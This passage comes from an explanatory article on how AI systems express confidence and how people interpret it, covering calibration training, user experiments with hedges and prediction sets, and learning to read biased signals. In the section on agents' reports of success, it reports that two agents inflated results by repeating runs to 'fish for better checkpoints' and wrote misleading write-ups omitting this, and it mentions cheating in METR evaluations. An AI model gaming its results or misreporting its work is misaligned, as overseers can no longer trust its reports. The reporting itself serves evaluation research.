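1. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1.
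2. A program compares the answer with the known solution and sets $c$ to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program computes the reward, $R = c - (q - c)^2$.
4. Training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely.

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, but a wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states $q = p$, and it then equals

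$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some earlier methods rewarded calibration alone, so a model could get a perfect score by writing a deliberately wrong answer and attaching 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another common way to reward accurate probabilities, could still favor this strategy even with the point for correctness. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a certainly wrong answer given 0% confidence.

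Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on new questions of that kind and on six other sets covering general knowledge, science and mathematics:

| Training and signal | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
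|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the calibration error almost exactly equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model gave close to 100% confidence every time. The AUC of 0.50 is consistent with this. On HotpotQA, the model's calibration error fell during training only because it got more answers right.

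RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Its benefit for discrimination looks smaller. On HotpotQA, the ordinarily trained model's token probabilities were badly miscalibrated but had a slightly higher AUC than RLCR's confidence scores (0.72 against 0.69). A user who could see those probabilities and had learned their scale would have done about as well without RLCR. But most people can't see token probabilities, and on the other datasets RLCR discriminated better (0.68 against 0.60).

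Outside the training domain, however, RLCR's calibration error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same out-of-domain question, the model's confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%. A user who had learned to trust its percentages on one kind of question would be misled on another, without any warning in the display.

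Damani and colleagues also trained a version on mathematics, first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of careful uncertainty analysis and then applying RLCR. On mathematics, this version had the lowest calibration error, 0.08, and an AUC of 0.78. On other subjects, its accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. The researchers suspect that the preliminary fine-tuning caused the model to lose some of its earlier knowledge.

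The method may also be hard to reproduce. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several attempts with a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter model. In the longest run, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. These runs had little tuning, so they don't refute the method. As an alternative, the paper uses supervised fine-tuning to transfer confidence from the model's internal states to its stated number. This reached a calibration error of 0.031 on questions like those in training. Work on the reward continues, for example in *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence that a model states about its reasoning.

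### What an agent's report of success is worth

AI agents now work on a task for hours or days and finish with a report. The report usually gives no percentage for the agent's confidence, so its claim of success serves as the confidence signal. That claim has to summarise hundreds of decisions, and the agent selects the evidence for it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that shows how a model's report on its own work can mislead. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training technique. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. After adjustment for slower training, Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods, and Fable's achieved none. Both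 models' write-ups nevertheless implied success.

The agents got their better-looking figures by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping good results, which raises the reported score by chance alone. If a useless method's scores vary randomly along a bell curve, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the true value. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the agents' mechanisms at length without making clear that these did little or came from existing work. Few individual statements were false, so a reader who checked them one by one could still have reached the wrong conclusion.

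Here the stated signal did not match the internal estimate. Transcripts of the agents' reasoning show that both recognised that repeated runs would inflate the scores, and Fable described the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, the agents left information out of their reports that would have helped a user. Epoch's researchers had to check every result, which cancels much of the saving from delegating the work.

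Two agents are too few to estimate how often a claim of success is true. But if agents claim success whatever happens, a user learns nothing from the claim beyond the agent's general success rate. Finished work can mislead in the same way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents completed all the engineering for two research projects and produced papers, but the researchers who had originally done those projects rejected both papers. One recurring fault was the agents' poor judgement about what makes research publishable, so an agent's assessment of its own paper would be unreliable even if the agent reported it honestly.

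*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) describes an evaluation of the model by the research organisation METR, which estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement, but the gap gives an idea of how far someone could overrate an agent by accepting every finished task without checking it.

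### Scores without a reader

Every score in these tests depends on an assumption about how the user responds to the model. The Brier score treats a percentage as if the user took it at face value. AA-Omniscience's net score fits a user who follows every answer and loses as much from a wrong one as she gains from a right one. If she lost three times as much from a wrong answer, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2, instead of 54 and 46. The results would also change if she guessed when Carbon refused to answer, or checked half of Fable's answers.

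AUC compares a model's confidence in each right answer with its confidence in each wrong one. But a tenant who sees a single answer marked 70% has no other answers to compare it with, and none of these benchmarks measure how she interprets the number.

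## Experiments that change the signal and leave users as they are

To learn how people interpret a confidence signal, researchers usually show everyone the same answers from the same system, some right and some wrong, and vary only the signal. One participant reads "ten days", while another, chosen at random, reads "I'm not sure, but it seems to be ten days". Since the answers are identical, any difference in behaviour beyond chance comes from the signal.

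The researchers then measure the share of right answers that people accept, $a_R$, separately from the share of wrong answers they accept, $a_W$. If the system is right with probability $r$, and a good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, the share of good decisions is

$$G = r\,a_R + (1-r)(1-a_W)$$

Suppose a warning lowers both acceptance rates by ten percentage points. If the system is right 80% of the time, $G$ falls by six points. If it is right half the time, $G$ stays the same, and if it is right only 20% of the time, $G$ rises by six points. Because this warning lowers reliance equally on right and wrong answers, its value depends entirely on how often the system is right. A signal that makes users rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones widens the gap between $a_R$ and $a_W$. An experimenter who reports only overall acceptance can't tell these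 two effects apart.

### What users infer from an ordinary answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's internal confidence is conveyed to the people who read its answers. They tested three models that are now old, using 350 multiple-choice questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, on subjects from high-school physics to professional topics, and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o mini. They calculated internal confidence from token probabilities. Because they chose questions from across the whole range of confidence, the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

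In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 answers with the model's ordinary explanation and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw the model's internal confidence. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that the researchers had altered to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The table compares the model's confidence with people's estimates:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
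|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Users, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Users, wording matched to confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Users, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Users, wording matched to confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

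Steyvers and colleagues define the calibration gap as the difference between the model's calibration error and the users', and the discrimination gap as the difference between their AUCs. With ordinary explanations, users of all three models were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence distinguished the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, users also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy.

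The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and the briefest version gave only the hedge and the answer. Longer explanations made people more confident in right and wrong answers alike, without making them better at spotting errors. Averaged over the three models, AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the hedge alone.

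### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The "matched" rows come from a simulation. In the second experiment, each question appeared in every version, whatever the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence: "not sure" for low, "somewhat sure" for medium, and "sure" for high. For GPT-3.5, this closed about 70% of the calibration gap and 65% of the discrimination gap. For PaLM2, it closed half of the calibration gap and 35% of the discrimination gap. For GPT-4o mini, it closed half of the discrimination gap, and users' estimates became better calibrated than the model's own confidence.

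These figures somewhat overstate the effect of matching, because the researchers chose the boundaries between low, middle and high confidence to give the best results on the same data. Matching closed a little over a third of each gap for GPT-3.5 when averaged over all the boundaries they tried. Results were similar for another 81 people who saw explanations with less formulaic hedges.

Here, a better signal was enough to improve users' beliefs without any training. Ordinary readers already understand the difference between "not sure" and "sure". In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of the answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% of those with "I'm completely sure it's". Finer distinctions are less dependable. People relied on 52% of the answers with "I'm pretty sure" and 80% of those with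 "I'm pretty certain", though the figures move in steps of four points, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase.

Matched wording improved participants' beliefs about the model's answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's. They scored 51% with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM2, just below the models' own 52% and 47%. They could tell which answers were doubtful but had no better answers to give. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. They were like the tenant who is right four times in ten whatever the system shows, and for whom a warning becomes useful once she can call the court.

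### Reliance that follows confidence without better decisions

An earlier experiment found this pattern with numerical confidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, which was well calibrated and given in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".

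People who weren't shown the AI's confidence chose its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Those who were shown it chose the AI's prediction much more often when confidence was above 80%, and slightly less often when it was below 60%. But their final accuracy was no better. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate than they were at every confidence level. People also found the AI's hard cases hard, so switching away from the AI when its confidence was low didn't improve their accuracy. When its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already.

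Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status, the most informative fact, from the AI and telling those participants that it was hidden. This changed neither how often people switched nor the value of the confidence score, perhaps because the AI lost only one point of accuracy without that fact. Each of the eight versions of the experiment had nine people, so a small gain in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed.

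Cases where people have something to add are a better test. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, had 50 people without medical training judge 15 photographs of skin marks as benign or cancerous, before and after seeing an AI's opinion. The AI was right on 12 of them. Participants' accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, still below the AI's 80%, yet most of them had correctly judged two of the three cases the AI got wrong.

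Participants saw no confidence, an uncalibrated percentage, a calibrated percentage or a sentence giving calibrated frequencies. The sentence said, for example, that in 100 samples like this one, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would be benign. Participants switched to the AI's answer more often at higher confidence only when they saw the frequencies. Calibrating the percentage made no clear difference, but Cao and colleagues point out that it changed the displayed numbers by only about eight points on average, which may be too little to change a decision. The sentence also explained what the number meant, while the percentages did not, so the benefit may come from the explanation rather than the use of frequencies.

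None of the displays protected people from the AI's errors. When someone had a correct first answer and the AI disagreed, they gave it up in 8 of 18 cases when no confidence was shown, 12 of 24 with the raw percentage, 14 of 23 with the calibrated percentage and 12 of 21 with frequencies. There are too few cases to rank the displays. The signal was also part of the problem, because the AI's uncalibrated confidence in its three wrong answers was 94%, 82% and 64%. Anyone who followed its confident answers would have followed at least one error, even if they read the display correctly.

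### Confidence attached to the wrong answers

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a confidence signal is often misleading. 184 people were given 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They solved each puzzle alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The advice was scripted and was right for ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had been right about 26% of the time.

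The researchers call a label calibrated if it shows high confidence on an individual answer that is right or low confidence on one that is wrong. Eight puzzles had such labels, seven had high confidence on a wrong answer or low confidence on a right one, and five had medium confidence. In the terms used so far, this tests discrimination, not calibration.

Advice with fitting labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points over people's first answers. Advice with misleading labels raised it by 2 points, which could be chance. Fregosi and colleagues measured the two kinds of mistake with ratios of odds:

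| | Low confidence | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice: odds of giving up a right answer, relative to keeping it | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Right advice: odds of keeping a wrong answer, relative to correcting it | 5.96 | 1.44 | 0.53 |

A value above 1 means that the mistake was more common than the right response. Even when wrong advice carried a high-confidence label, people who had started with the right answer kept it more often than they switched. The greater danger was that people with a wrong answer usually rejected right advice when it carried a low-confidence label. They were much more likely to accept right advice with a high-confidence label. Most people started with a wrong answer, so they had many more chances to reject good advice than to be misled by bad advice.

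Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label fitted the answer in eight, only slightly more often than chance. People followed the labels, and nobody had warned them that the labels were unreliable. They rated advice with fitting labels as slightly more useful, 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale, and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed the mismatches. But the acceptance rates would be explained just as well if people had believed every label.

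Unlike in the usual design, everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so the puzzles with misleading labels may have been harder. No group saw the advice without labels. The direction of the effect is believable because it agrees with the phrase ratings and with Steyvers and colleagues' results, but some of the 18-point difference may come from the puzzles.

### Hedges placed at random and hedges placed well

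A hedge can reduce reliance even when it carries no information. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. The researchers hedged right and wrong answers equally often, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

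People who saw "I'm not sure, but it seems..." agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedge, and they answered more questions correctly. An impersonal hedge, "There is uncertainty, but it seems...", had effects in the same direction, but they were weaker and could be due to chance.

It is surprising that uninformative hedges improved accuracy. For yes-or-no questions and a system that is right half the time, the formula for good decisions gives people's accuracy and reduces to

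$$G = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_R - a_W)$$

People must have become more selective, because an equal fall in both acceptance rates would have left accuracy unchanged. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to people agreeing with wrong answers less often. Participants could follow links and search the web, so the hedges probably reminded them to check the answers and so helped them find the wrong ones.

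A poorly placed hedge has a different effect when users have nothing to check it against. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and an AI tries to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person usually can't see which piece the AI has placed. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1 and asked whether they would accept each placement or step in. The placements were always the same, and only 36% of them were right.

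| What people saw | Accept right placements | Accept wrong placements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| Message plus exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| Description, plus hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

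(The last column uses unrounded figures.)

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong placements equally often. An exact description expresses no confidence, but it let them compare the piece with the one they wanted, and they accepted far fewer wrong placements without rejecting more right ones. Adding hedges to wrong placements helped further and left people about as selective as those who could see the board. The researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which no real system could do.

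The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty are the realistic version. Compared with the description alone, they reduced acceptance of right placements by 18 points and of wrong placements by only 7. With about 42 people per group, neither change was statistically clear. The model's uncertainty hardly tracked its errors on these placements. 29 of its 42 hedges (69%) were on wrong placements, compared with about 64% expected from random hedging.

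In the formula, these hedges slightly reduce the share of good decisions, from 56% to 54%, even though the system is wrong most of the time. If people responded the same way to a system that was right 80% of the time, the share would drop from 71% to 58%. Poorly placed hedges therefore do more harm when the system is more accurate. Poelitz and colleagues recorded only what people said they would do. In a live game, stepping in takes effort, so people might do it less often.

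### More uncertainty information, and signals that people pass over

Designers have to decide how much uncertainty to show, as well as where to show it. *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students received an AI's diagnostic recommendations with no uncertainty information, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both amounts gave participants a more accurate picture of the AI and improved their mental workload, but the large amount did not make the AI seem more transparent.

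Participants with a more accurate understanding of the AI and a better workload also relied on it more appropriately. Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of uncertainty information is best. Their argument depends on participants' understanding and workload, which they measured but did not assign at random. People who understand an AI better may differ in other ways that also affect their reliance, so the evidence that uncertainty information helped is stronger than the evidence for how it helped.

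When other clues are available, people may hardly use confidence scores. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced quiz players over 24 games. For some questions, teams agreed on an answer of their own, then saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and settled on a final answer. An observer noted the reasons that players gave for revising their answers:

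- Agreement between AIs guided 54.8% of revisions.
- The players' own knowledge guided 35.0%.
- Explanations guided 4.4%.
- Confidence scores guided 2.2%, and only 52.3% of these revisions were right.

The players lost little by ignoring the scores, because when people and AIs disagreed, choosing the answer by its stated confidence did about as well as chance. The 16 AIs came from different developers, so a score of 90% could mean different things from different systems, and a player would have had to recode each system's scores separately. Agreement between two AIs needs no recoding, but like the agreement score from repeated sampling, it fails when the same mistake is repeated. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams dropped a correct first answer more than 10% of the time. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the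 time.

The teams still did well overall. They answered 42.8% of the questions correctly before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards, while picking one of the two AIs at random would have given 59.4%. But Gor and colleagues did not vary the confidence scores at random. Their results show which clues skilled players prefer when the scores are poor, and the players might have given more attention to good scores.

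### Prediction sets

Unlike the earlier signals, which are each attached to a single answer, a prediction set lists one or more candidate answers, with a guarantee that the right one is on the list at least, say, 90% of the time. The length of the list is the confidence signal. For the eviction notice, the tenant might see "five, ten or thirty days" if the system is unsure and "ten days" alone if it is not.

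The standard method, conformal prediction, builds the list in these steps:

1. Take 99 test questions with known answers, and record the confidence that the system gives to the right answer for each.
2. Sort these 99 values and take the tenth lowest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, list every candidate whose confidence is at or above the threshold.

If the new question comes from the same source as the test questions, its right answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is then at most 10 in 100, so

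$$P(\text{right answer is on the list}) \ge 0.9$$

The method works even if the confidence scores are much too high, because only their order matters. Replacing 90% and 40% with 99% and 80% throughout would produce the same lists. A user who sees a prediction set therefore doesn't have to correct for miscalibration that preserves the order of the scores. But the method can't make up for scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones well, which produce long lists that don't help her choose.

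The guarantee is also only an average, like calibration. Suppose the list always contains the right answer for 60 easy questions out of 100, but only 75% of the time for the 40 hard ones. It then contains the right answer for 60 + 30 = 90 of the 100 questions, which meets a 90% guarantee, but a user with a hard question has a one in four chance of getting a list without the right answer. The guarantee also doesn't cover which answer the user picks from the list. If she picks the right one 80% of the time when it is there, she can count on being right only 72% of the time across all questions.

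Prediction sets suit a user who has information the system lacks. A doctor who sees three possible diagnoses may be able to rule out two based on her examination of the patient, while a single answer marked 50% would have left her to think of the alternatives herself. An unranked list may be worse than a single best answer for users with no relevant knowledge, like most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants. The method also needs a clear set of candidate answers, so it can be used for multiple-choice questions but not for a page of legal advice.

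### What one short session can show

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. Participants answered eight questions in Kim et al., judged 15 photographs without learning the right answers in Cao et al., and solved 20 puzzles in Fregosi et al. Sessions this short measure how people first interpret a signal. That is the right measure for the tenant, who may ask a chatbot about eviction only once in her life.

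A short experiment of this kind is weak evidence about someone who uses the same system every day, because she may reinterpret the signal once she sees enough outcomes. Suppose answers marked 90% are right 60% of the time. Even a user who kept perfect records would need the outcomes of about a dozen such answers to detect this with about a 10% risk of a false alarm and the same risk of a miss. If the true rate is 80%, she would need about 80. A short session with several confidence levels can't supply that many, so it will tend to make a miscalibrated signal look more harmful, and recalibration more valuable, than they would be for practised users with feedback.

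Experience with the system may also come to matter more than the signal. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the confidence attached to each prediction had minimal effect on trust, while the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed had larger effects. People have little chance to observe a system's accuracy in a first session.

The systems in these experiments were also wrong unusually often. Experimenters need many errors to measure how often people accept them, so they choose hard questions or script an AI that fails half the time. A participant who has just seen several mistakes has reason to read the next hedge carefully, but someone whose assistant has been right 50 times in a row may not look at it. None of these experiments ran long enough to test this.

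## Experiments that change the user and leave the system as it is

A user who trusts an overconfident system's confidence signals may stop doing so after seeing enough of its mistakes, but most experiments on these signals end too early for that to happen. To find out what users can learn, researchers keep the system the same and give users practice, pay them for accuracy, or teach them about AI or their own judgement.

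### Learning to read a biased signal

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, isolated the effect of practice. Their 200 participants each played 50 rounds, which took about nine minutes. In every round they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI judged more common and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. They said whether the AI was right, got immediate feedback, and earned a cent for each correct answer. Each display had equal numbers of dots of each colour, so only the stated confidence could help participants judge the AI's answer. The AI counted as right in half of the rounds.

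Each participant saw one of four kinds of signal, chosen at random and constant throughout:

| Signal | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

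At first, people did seven points worse with the overconfident signal than with the standard one, but by the end they did no worse. The test for complements gives $I$ = (86 − 87) − (62 − 55) = −8, so practice and a better-centred signal were substitutes, as the theory predicts for monotone miscalibration.

Practice also helped people with the standard signal, which was neither overconfident nor underconfident, so much of the improvement came from learning to use the number at all. But people with the overconfident signal did learn to correct for it. Someone who took its numbers literally, and guessed at random when it showed 50%, would have scored about 75% regardless of practice. Participants scored higher than that, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%.

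The standard signal was itself badly calibrated. Li and Steyvers drew its confidence values from two bell curves on the log-odds scale, with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The true log-odds that an answer marked $c$ is right are therefore

$$\frac{1-(-1)}{0.5^2}\,\log\frac{c}{1-c} = 8\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

An answer marked 60% was right about 96% of the time, and one marked 40% about 4% of the time. The chance of being right changed just as sharply with the other signals, but around a stated confidence of 73% for the overconfident signal and 27% for the underconfident one, instead of 50%. All four groups therefore had to learn that a small difference in stated confidence could mean a large difference in the chance of being right.

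### How the correction builds up

To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which the user turns the stated confidence $c$ into a believed chance $v$ that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The number $b$ is her baseline trust, which raises or lowers her belief at every confidence level. The number $w$ is her sensitivity to the signal. It is 1 if she takes differences in confidence at face value, 0 if she ignores them, and negative if she reads the scale backwards. After each round she compares her belief with the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

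$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g-v) \qquad\quad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the step sizes and differ between rounds where the AI was right and rounds where it was wrong.

A new user with the average starting values has $b$ = 0.60 and $w$ = 0.69. When the AI shows 80%, which has log-odds of 1.39, her belief has log-odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39 = 1.56, or 83%. Suppose the AI is wrong. With the rates estimated for errors by the overconfident system, 0.46 and 0.05, $b$ falls by 0.46 × 0.83 to 0.22 and $w$ falls to 0.63. The next time she sees 80%, her belief is 75%. The mistake lowers her trust across the rest of the scale too. For example, her belief about answers marked 50% falls from 65% to 55%, although she has learned nothing about them directly.

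In the model, her belief crosses 50% where the log-odds of the stated confidence equal $-b/w$. The starting averages put that cut-off at about 30%, so a typical newcomer would accept nearly anything. After 50 rounds, the averages imply a cut-off of 66% for the overconfident signal (the best possible is 73%) and 29% for the underconfident signal (the best possible is 27%). Newcomers' low cut-off was already close to the best one for the underconfident signal, which may be why it did them no harm at the start.

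Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the three groups whose signal ran in the right direction, still far below the correct value of 8. Low sensitivity does little harm when users can only accept or reject the AI's advice, because only the cut-off matters. It would matter to a user who had to weigh the AI's chance of being right against her own.

### A signal that runs backwards

People with the reversed signal had to learn that high confidence was a warning. Their average accuracy of 69% at the end combines learners and non-learners. Li and Steyvers defined non-learners as people who were right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds. With the reversed signal, 44% of people were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% for each of the other signals.

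Learners and non-learners both began by expecting higher confidence to mean higher accuracy. The learners reversed this expectation and ended with a sensitivity of −2.15. The non-learners ended at 0.01, which means that they had stopped using the confidence score. Ignoring a misleading signal is better than believing it, but it left them guessing. The loan officer would face a harder version of the same problem. She should read the bank's scale backwards for her lukewarm applicants and never forwards, but she would first have to notice which applicants needed the backwards reading.

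The experiment made learning easy in several ways, so its result is best read as an upper limit on how fast ordinary users recode. Feedback was immediate and complete, as the regret bounds for aligned signals also assume. The AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, they would have seen two or three. Stated confidence also separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, and a participant who interpreted it without error could have scored 97%. Language models with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 give users a much noisier signal to learn from. Participants also had no opinion of their own to combine with the AI's, so the experiment can't show whether people learn to avoid the radiologists' mistake of counting shared evidence twice.

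### Reading confidence into speed

Many systems don't state their confidence, but users infer it anyway. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched another person or a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the chooser seemed from 0 to 100. The same statistical model generated both choosers' behaviour.

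Choosers seemed more confident when they chose faster, and this effect was slightly stronger for the robot. People tend to answer faster when they are sure, so speed is a fair clue to their confidence. With a chatbot, a delay may only mean that the servers are busy, so a tenant who finds a quick "ten days" reassuring may be relying on a speed that has nothing to do with confidence.

Participants also rated the robot as more confident than the person, 54 against 46, although both performed equally well. The gap persisted when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm". It was smaller for general-knowledge questions and disappeared, on average, when the task was to name the emotion on a face. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people started with beliefs about what machines are good at, and tested this with two algorithms. Participants first saw one perform well (79% right)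 and the other poorly (54%). Both then got 65% right, but participants still rated the one that had done better at first as more confident, by about four points.

These impressions probably affect reliance. In another of the seven experiments, people made a choice, received advice and could then switch. When the adviser disagreed with them, the odds of switching were about four times as high for an algorithm as for an equally accurate person. That comparison is between advisers, not response speeds, so it doesn't establish that fast answers are more persuasive. The choices also took seconds and involved no conversation.

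### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

Before deciding whether to trust an answer, a user may have to decide whether she knows enough to give one herself. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this decision, with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

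In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions. People who could consult it declined 6%. In the fourth of the five, participants in some groups earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, with a reminder at every question:

| | Declined | Right | Wrong | Average winnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% | – |
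| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% | −0.5 cents |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% | – |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% | −6.0 cents |

(The last two columns follow from the others.)

People with money at stake and access to the AI would have been six cents per question better off if they had always said "I don't know." The stakes made them more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often and got more right. But most of the effect of having the AI remained. Results were similar when the advice appeared without being requested. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake had an average confidence in their answers of 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

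The fact that the advice was usually wrong does not rule out sensible delegation, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it does. Participants had no way of knowing that the questions were chosen to defeat the model, and three stronger models the researchers tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Someone used to a good chatbot had some reason to believe this one, and had nothing to lose when wrong answers had no consequences. Better evidence of over-reliance is that participants behaved differently when there were stakes, even though they had learned nothing new about the AI. At least some of them must have had doubts that they acted on only when something was at stake.

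### Paying people to check

Doubt is more useful when the user can test the answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer that people can rule out with a little work. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which followed hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short rationale.

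In the first experiment, people opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. At these rates, if half the advice is right, people correctly accept or reject it 56% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. These rates describe people who chose to ask, who may trust AI more than those who didn't. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not clearly less confident.

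Another experiment, with 450 people, gave some of them 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right:

| | Neither | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Follow right advice, having asked | 88% | 92% |
| Follow wrong advice, having asked | 80% | 58% |
| Accuracy on a puzzle without the AI | 42% | 64% |
| Accuracy with the AI available | 50% | 63% |
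| Accuracy when the available advice was wrong | 31% | 46% |

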